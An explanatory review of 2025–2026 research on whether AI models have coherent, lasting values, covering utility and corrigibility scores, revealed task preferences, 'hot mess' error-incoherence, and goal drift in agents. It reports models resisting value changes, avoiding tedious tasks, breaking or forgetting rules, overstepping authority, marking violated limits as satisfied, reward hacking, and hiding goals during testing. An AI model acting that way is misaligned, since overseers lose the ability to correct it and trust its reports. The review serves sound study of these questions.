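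Some of the preferences were disturbing. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives there, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It may deny such preferences if asked directly.

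### The corrigibility score

A corrigible AI accepts changes to its values. To measure corrigibility, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, such as preferring falling poverty to a kayak, and described a future in which the model would rank them the other way round. They called a reversal more severe if the model's present utilities for the two outcomes were further apart. They then added these futures to the list of outcomes and calculated the model's utility for each future.

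The corrigibility score is the correlation between how severely a future would reverse the model's present preferences and the model's utility for that future. A strongly negative score means that the model assigns lower utility to futures with more severe reversals. Scores fell as models got larger, so larger models were less inclined to accept large changes to their future values. The goal preservation argument predicts this for any agent that judges the future by its present goals.

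The researchers say that this does not show that present-day models actively resist changes to their values. The models were only comparing descriptions.

Even as a measure of attitudes, the score is hard to interpret. A model that answers almost at random will score near zero, because random answers don't correlate with anything. Larger models answer more consistently, so their scores may move away from zero even if the models are no more attached to their values. The score also doesn't measure how much a model dislikes change in general. A model that strongly disliked all reversals about equally would score near zero, and would look more corrigible than one that mildly disliked only the severe ones. And a future in which an AI cares more about a kayak than about world poverty sounds bad to most people, so a model might rate it low even if it has no preference for keeping its own values.

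Another experiment in the same study suggests that outsiders can change these preferences easily. The researchers used one language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model could not resist the training, so we can't tell from this experiment what a more capable model would do if it could.

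### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Someone who prefers a decent generator to a bicycle should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether models' preferences extend to new outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After several checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, making each comparison 20 times.

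Each step is better than the last, so a model should choose it over any given alternative at least as often as it chose the step before. Ajayi and colleagues counted a set of seven choice rates as coherent only if the rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sets were coherent. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

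The models usually recognised the better of two steps on the same ladder, choosing it in 97.3% of direct comparisons. So a model might prefer the excellent generator to the decent one, yet choose the decent one over the bicycle more often than it chooses the excellent one over the bicycle.

The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 was more coherent than the smallest or the largest. With reasoning turned off, the pass rate was 25.3% for the smallest version, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, with the smallest model improving the most.

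The test is very strict in one way, because each set of choice rates has six steps at which it can fall. If the chance of a fall were only 8% at each step, about 40% of the sets would fail. The rates mostly rose overall, and on about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices. But the test is also lenient, because a model that ignored the differences between steps would have flat rates and pass every time. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average choice rates stayed notably flat from the worst versions to the best.

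Ajayi and colleagues found less coherence on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom, than on saving lives and species. They suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but they used only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

Mazeika and colleagues may still be right that coherence grows with size over the range they studied, which included models with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The clearest size comparison in *Incoherent Values?* is between three versions of one recent model, and developers often train small versions to imitate large ones. Coherence might rise quickly as models become competent and then level off.

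### Working for a preferred outcome

A person who cares about a charity may work harder if the charity will benefit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models for the same effect, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utility functions for outcomes such as saving people of a certain nationality, saving animals or adopting a policy. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

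The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

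Across 8,400 comparisons, the judges preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The size of the gap in utility made no difference, and even the promise of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

The models could write better when prompted to. Judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well, and 61.2% of the time when they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The writing got worse when the promised outcome was harmful. Judges preferred work done for a harmful cause over work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. But the researchers had picked causes that developers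 had probably trained models to avoid, so this may be a trained reaction.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern. They could still be one, because a preference can affect a model's behaviour without improving its writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models then available, because of the cost.

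### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these studies, a model's stated preference has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead had 20 models from 10 providers choose one of two tasks and then do it.

In one experiment, models chose between two tasks of the same kind, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter option more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This aversion to tedious work was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second correlation was not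 statistically significant.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers also let models write about anything they liked and used another model to invent questions that would lead to similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the real ones. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. When choosing between tasks from different occupations, they favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate.

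Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not train models to have many of these preferences, since customers want help with tedious work. But they couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training. The researchers built the leisure questions from text that models produce most readily, so models may prefer those questions simply because the answers come most readily. Making a model do the task it picks gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which task it does.

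On the Quora questions, more capable models gave fewer circular answers, with a correlation of −0.67. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues compared only the trends and did not ask their own models to state preferences about the same tasks. On the occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, and not statistically significant, once Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position, either first or second. They consider this exclusion unnecessary, because they regard a model that picks by position as incoherent whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues treat picking by position as a way of expressing indifference. Researchers therefore disagree about how coherent models are partly because they interpret a model differently when it answers "A" both before and after the options are swapped.

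Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences directly in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which weights on a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral would best explain the choices. If deferral is not an option, a model that treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the probability is above 20%.

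The researchers also asked the models what costs they would use. The stated costs correctly predicted between 24% and 60% of decisions, depending on the model and the wording. Picking one of the three options at random would predict a third. The fitted costs predicted between 61% and 82%, but in some settings the models almost always deferred, which made their decisions easier to predict. When the researchers told a model which costs to use, its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and occasionally they moved the wrong way.

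Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the fitted costs. The models then acted as though deferring was more costly, even when they had supplied the probability themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in games. Preferences fitted to models' answers often mispredicted what the models did in the final round, and most consistently mispredicted how much money the models would end up with.

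### The model or the character

Philosophers disagree about whether a model whose choices fit one set of preferences really wants anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. For example, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using the model's internal activity, a probe then classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

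Goldstein and Levinstein consider two philosophical traditions on dispositions to act. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, go by a system's behaviour as a whole, while representationalists, such as Fodor, also require the right kind of internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein see the crucial issue as whether a model's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive.

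The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues have developed a different view, in which a language model plays characters. By default, a chatbot plays a helpful assistant, and any goal belongs to the assistant, not the model. Some people go further and suppose that a single hidden agent plays all the characters.

These views predict different things when the prompt changes. If a model has desires of the kind interpretationists look for, rewording a question should not change its ranking of outcomes, although new information might. If a new role overturns the ranking, an interpretationist can attribute separate desires to each role, or perhaps a general desire to play roles well, but not one set of desires about kayaks and poverty. On the role-play view, the ranking should change when, and only when, the character does. Representationalists expect any change in the ranking to come with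 a change in something inside the model that drives its choices. If there is a hidden agent behind the roles, some of its own preferences should appear in all of them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave very similar rankings when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, had different labels or appeared inside long software logs. But changing the role a model played could change its rankings a lot. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The role-play view predicts both results, but they don't rule out an underlying agent, since a person with firm opinions can also imitate people who disagree with them.

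Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such an agent inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They recorded which of two tasks each model chose, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's internal activity. The probe identified a direction in that activity, which they call the preference vector. Adding the vector to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other raised the chance of Gemma choosing the first task to about 99%, and doing the reverse lowered it to about 1%. Gemma's choices therefore depend on this activity. No one has shown the same for the map that researchers found with probes in the maze-solving language model.

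They then told the models to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, whereas a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have been wrong about them more often than right. Gemma's activity along this direction was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it played the assistant, and lower when it played the evil character. Adding the vector also controlled the choices of every character they tried it on, and it could make the evil character more evil.

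So the characters seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating tasks, but use it to favour different things. This satisfies part of what representationalists ask for, and it fits the role-play view well. The researchers found no clear sign of the common preferences one might expect if there were a hidden agent behind all the characters. But they tested only seven characters in the main experiments, and a hidden agent's preferences might concern something other than which task to do.

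### When a fitted preference could be locked in

A fitted utility function would describe values that could be locked in only if it predicted what a model does when it has power, as well as which lettered option it picks. The experiments with real tasks and medical decisions come closer to testing this, but a model choosing between Quora questions has very little power. The function would also have to extend to outcomes that nobody had asked the model about, because an AI running a government would face many of them. The ladder experiments suggest that the general direction of a model's preferences may carry over to new cases while the details do not. That might be enough to lock in a broad value such as saving lives, but not an exact exchange rate between two goods.

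The preferences would also have to be the same in every role, or something would have to keep the model in one role, which seems easier. A government could give a model the same instructions every day, and the assistant's preferences would then guide its decisions for as long as the arrangement lasted, even if those preferences belonged only to a character. But anyone who could get the model to play a different character could change the government's values without retraining the model or altering its stored copy.

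The preferences would also have to survive retraining and replacement. A model might protect them by preventing people from retraining it, but a low corrigibility score is weak evidence that any model would try. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If that continued, preferences might survive without protection, because a new model might arrive at nearly the same ones as the model it replaced. The similarity would last only while developers kept using similar text and methods, and in the experiment with the simulated assembly, a little extra training moved a small model away from its original preferences.

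## Models that fail inconsistently: the "hot mess" experiments

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail the same way every time, like the game-playing AI that ran to the right and ignored the coin, while a system with no steady goal should fail differently on each attempt. Researchers can therefore learn something about a model's goals from its mistakes, without asking what it prefers. In experiments published in 2026, language models' mistakes were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer. The researchers took this as evidence that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a goal nobody trained it to have, but critics thought the experiments showed much less.

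### Does intelligence make an agent less coherent?

The experiments grew out of what Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, called the hot mess theory of intelligence. According to the theory, agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, meaning that they pursue one goal less consistently. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they want incompatible things, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. The story of the paperclip maker assumes instead that a very intelligent machine will also be very coherent.

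To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one who had written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence group judged how well "a single fixed utility function" explained each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

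The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question. Some may have rated how simple each thing is to describe. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, but it seems coherent because a short description covers everything it does. A rat is harder to describe. By Bennett's rule, though, there is much more reason to say the rat has a goal, because "it wants water" would explain both why it pulls the lever and everything else it does to get a drink.

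The choice of entities may also have produced some of the pattern. Institutions usually become well known by being clever or single-minded. If a list leaves out those that are neither, the two qualities will seem to conflict among the rest, even if they are unrelated in general.

Even if the theory is right, an incoherent agent can be more effective than a coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently scores 8, while one with an ability of 100 that uses only 30% scores 30. In the LessWrong discussion, the writer gwern similarly argued that a human may be far less coherent than an amoeba but can kill any number of amoebas with a splash of bleach, often without meaning to. Gwern added that the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence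 but still passes laws that bind the people who ranked it. An AI government might likewise lock in a country's values without having consistent goals.

### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with repeated tests. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

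error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. The researchers then calculated what share of the error came from variance, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

This is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes on every attempt. It is 1 if the model's answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

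Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times. Each question has four options, and each model is wrong 30% of the time. The first model always gets the same seven questions right, and on each of the other three it always picks the same wrong option. On every question, the second model picks the right option 70% of the time and each wrong option 10% of the time.

We can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the others. To measure the error, we take the difference between each number and the one in the right answer, square the differences and add them up. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores 2 because two of its four numbers are off by 1. Both models therefore have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The first model never varies, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's average answer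 gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the others, so

bias² = (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12.

The remaining 0.48 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with this one.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers ran these experiments in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all of which are well behind today's best models. The tests included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. They also included SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix faults in real software and automatic checks test whether the repair works. On SWE-bench, a check that a model failed every time added only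 to its bias, while a check that it failed only some of the time also added to its variance. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

On all of these tests, errors were more incoherent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

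This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. A question may have one tempting answer that takes two lines to justify, while each of the others takes a page. Short attempts will then all end in the tempting answer, and long ones will be spread across the others, whichever model is answering. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that a model may reason for a long time because it is unsure, and that its answers may vary for the same reason.

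Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger versions still made fewer errors on these questions, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Averaging several attempts made a model's errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. For the second model in the example above, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging would not help the first model, which makes the same mistakes every time. It is also of little use to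 an agent whose actions are irreversible, because the agent cannot repeat an action such as deleting a company's database and average the results.

In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Each network learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers infer that a network learns which point to aim for sooner than it learns to keep heading there.

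This was the closest the experiments came to studying the pursuit of a goal directly. But the networks made no random choices, so a network that started twice from the same point would take the same route. The variance must therefore have come from differences between starting points, whereas a language model can be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question.

### What the measure leaves out

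In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is bad at pursuing goals, but a nearly perfect model can have high error-incoherence. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but that is no reason to think that it couldn't coherently pursue goals that conflict with ours. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question.

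A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of these points, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and in their revised blog post Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

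RobertM also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small network may miss the lowest point of a surface because it can't find it, not because it is aiming somewhere else. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by models from 11 families on long tasks that required software tools. When a model failed a task every time, it tended to take the same wrong path, which the paper treats as a sign that it lacked the necessary ability. Models varied most on tasks that they sometimes completed. Consistent failure is therefore weak evidence that a model has the wrong goal.

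Scattered behaviour is also weak evidence that a model has no goal. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves are as scattered as possible. Similarly, if a model's goal is to fail a multiple-choice test and it picks at random among the three wrong options, a third of its error counts as variance even though it never gives the right answer.

One reader defended the paper's basic reasoning, arguing that if AI becomes capable before it learns the right goal, its failures should mostly be consistent, because a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that AI is not developing this way. The reader called this evidence extremely weak, which seems right. RobertM replied that an AI hiding its goals could look friendly and inconsistent for as long as people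 were testing it.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one state to another as it writes, and only a vanishingly small share of the systems that do this steadily pursue one fixed objective. RobertM answers, with help from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training reliably produces them. The incoherence argument has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming that Belrose and Pope rejected. Developers are now working hard to train models that succeed at long tasks.

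Even when a model's failures really are scattered, they can have different causes. One agent may read at the start that it must not touch a live database, lose track of this after hours of work, and delete the database. Another may delete it because it never checked whether the database was live. A third may know that it is live and delete it anyway, because it gives too little weight to the harm. We could investigate the cause by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to ask for more information. If it still deletes the database, its values are probably at fault. The error-incoherence measure does not distinguish between these agents, although only the third has a problem with its goals.

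The researchers acknowledge two further limits. We can measure bias only if we know the right answer, so the method works for exam questions and software tests but not for hidden or open-ended goals. They also believe that, on their tasks, the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. If an objective is wrong, bias has two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − what the developers intended).

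For example, developers might reward a customer service chatbot for high ratings when they want it to solve customers' problems. As the chatbot becomes more capable, it gets better at earning high ratings, so its variance and the first part of its bias shrink towards zero. The second part of the bias remains and eventually makes up nearly all of the error, perhaps because the chatbot flatters every customer. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more work on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A mistaken objective is also more likely than scattered errors to lead to lock-in, because a capable AI would pursue it consistently.

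### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Models can be useful for very long projects, which would not be true if they simply became less reliable the longer they worked. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company told groups of agents to explore different approaches, moved agents over from other problems and merged the groups' findings. According to company figures quoted in Willison's post of the same name (2026), the agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages while working on this problem. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can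 check every step.

This success is compatible with scattered failures. Error-incoherence measures what share of a model's error comes from scatter, not how much error there is. A search for a proof can also succeed when most attempts fail, since it needs only one that works. Suppose 300 groups work independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A majority vote would be useless because nearly all the groups would fail, but Lean can confirm any proof that works. The real groups shared their findings, so they were not independent, but trying different approaches probably still helped. We can't infer from this result how often such runs fail, because OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and announced a solution to this one.

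Long projects also need some way to catch mistakes. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, and cannot correct mistakes, has probability pᴺ of getting all N steps right. If p is 0.999, the agent has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps right, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 10,000 right.

In practice, one mistake also makes others more likely. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) puts it, "a confused agent tends to stay confused". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent departed from the usual way of using its tools, its next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In the paper's simple model of a long run, success depends mainly on how often the agent notices a mistake and recovers.

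*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by agents that wrote software or operated computers. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. The failures were also silent, so people may easily miss incoherence in a long run. Sohl-Dickstein had expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of an AI's development, and therefore less dangerous than a hidden goal.

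### Scattered errors and lasting values

The Navier–Stokes agents worked towards one result for 88 hours, so we can predict much of what they did from their goal. But OpenAI gave them that goal, and Lean could confirm that they had reached it. An AI trying to govern well would have no such check, so if it gradually came to misread its instructions, no program could prove that it had gone wrong. An AI could therefore be extremely reliable at tasks with checkable answers and still fail to keep its values steady.

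Inconsistency between attempts is different from value drift. An AI that chooses between two laws at random each day is inconsistent, but a frozen copy of it would choose with the same odds in a thousand years. Even so, one of its random choices, such as handing power to a dictator, might be impossible to undo, and could lock in values that the AI would have rejected on almost any other day.

An AI can also behave inconsistently across attempts while pursuing a single goal within each one. Suppose that a hundred copies of an AI each settle on a different goal in the first hour and then stick to it. The copies would behave very differently from one another, but a copy that took power would still impose its own goal. Error-incoherence cannot distinguish these copies from a hundred that never settle on anything, because it measures how much results vary between attempts, not how consistent the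 AI is within each attempt. The reader who defended the paper doubted that such an AI would be stable, since it might pick one goal at random today and another tomorrow. That is plausible if the AI has to work out its goal afresh each day, but it could also write the goal down and consult it later.

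## An agent told to keep to one task: whether an assigned goal lasts

An AI agent, a model that acts over many steps, can depart from the goal in its written instructions. Researchers call this goal drift. It is narrower than value drift because it concerns a goal that somebody assigned and usually happens within a single run.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. In each run, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gave the model one goal, either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned or to maximise profit. In each simulated quarter, the model read forecasts, looked up emissions, and bought and sold stocks. The researchers made the clean companies grow slowly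 and the dirty ones quickly, so no purchase could serve both goals.

The researchers then put pressure on the models. A model with the emissions goal might read that rival funds had dropped their environmental rules and prospered, or that a pension fund's retirees were losing money because of its strategy. Colleagues interrupted with technical questions. Once the model began to drift, news articles praised the new direction. No message told it to change its goal. Appeals to help someone worked better than blunt demands.

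The main score compares how a model spent its budget with and without the pressure:

drift = share spent on stocks that fit the goal, without pressure − share spent on them, with pressure.

A model that put 80% of its budget into clean companies without the emails and 60% with them scored 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as 0 and ran each version 20 times.

Over 30 quarters, all four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A blunter prompt, which called the assigned goal the model's only goal and told it to ignore the other one completely, removed nearly all the drift. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have come from a sensible reading of it, since a human manager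 whose job is to make money would not usually conclude that complaints about pollution were irrelevant.

In a harder version, the model's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund held 5 billion dollars. It then had to notice that the fund had reached this figure, sell the dirty stocks and buy clean ones. The first phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, or about 90,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0 for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes left a few old stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. In general, models were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

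The models drifted more when the first phase was longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced that phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the models' own replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing patterns in their own past behaviour, although the statistical evidence was weak.

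### Stronger models

Newer models pass the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with the profit goal and an explicit prompt, and none drifted noticeably during 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 quarters while drifting from its assigned goal. Each model could read the whole record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. Every takeover began from the same record, produced by one weak model, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. But if a company replaces its AI halfway through a project and hands over the old model's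 files, the new model might pick up the old one's habits.

In late 2026, *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer jobs, with nobody trying to divert them from the task. The agents built computer games from written specifications, which took hours and around a thousand calls to the model. Another model reviewed a sample of each agent's actions and judged whether they still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, it judged that 96% to 100% of the sampled actions did, and the share was no lower at the end of the largest builds than at the start.

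An agent can stay on a task without finishing it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to collect a set number of items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

### Forgetting, persuasion and a goal of one's own

Suppose the fund manager is told to cut emissions but buys shares in an oil company. It may have forgotten the instruction, or the emails may have persuaded it that the retirees matter more than cutting emissions. It may also have preferred profit all along and followed the instruction only until it found a good excuse not to. Repeating the instruction would prevent forgetting, and hiding the emails would prevent persuasion, but neither would change a preference the agent had from the start.

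An agent can forget its instructions during a long run. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a run gets too long, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but more than a third of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may be recorded only in the conversation.

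An agent that loses a rule and then breaks it may have done so for another reason. In the programming task, the agents that cheated had begun doing so before the first summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the cause more directly, with rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule that was in their context, but they broke rules 30% of the time after a summary. When the summary omitted the rule, one model, GLM-5.1, broke it 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero, which is strong evidence that forgetting the rule caused the violations.

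Agents also break rules they can recite. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models a research brief with firm limits, then kept asking for improvements, such as a more novel design or an extra component. The models could restate the limits almost perfectly throughout. Yet one AI judge found runs in which a model stated the limits correctly but stretched or broke at least one, ranging from 8% of runs for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. A second judge was harsher on every model. The first judge considered most of the lapses small, but human raters also found more violations under pressure.

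This rules out forgetting, but it doesn't show that the models were persuaded. They may have taken the latest request as permission to relax the limits, or may not have noticed that they had crossed them. When they listed the limits in their final proposals, they nearly always marked the ones they had crossed as satisfied. Such lapses can be regular, unlike the scattered errors in the "hot mess" experiments. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), when an agent overstepped its authority on a task at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of repeated runs on average.

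*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents keep following a rule that favours one value over another, such as speed over security. Each agent received 12 requests in a row. To detect persuasion, the researchers compared runs with and without code comments that argued against the rule. To look for a preference of the agent's own, they also swapped the two values. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule every time by the ninth request. It rarely broke the rule when the values were swapped. A second model, which looked for signs that the agent was breaking the rule deliberately, found the same trend.

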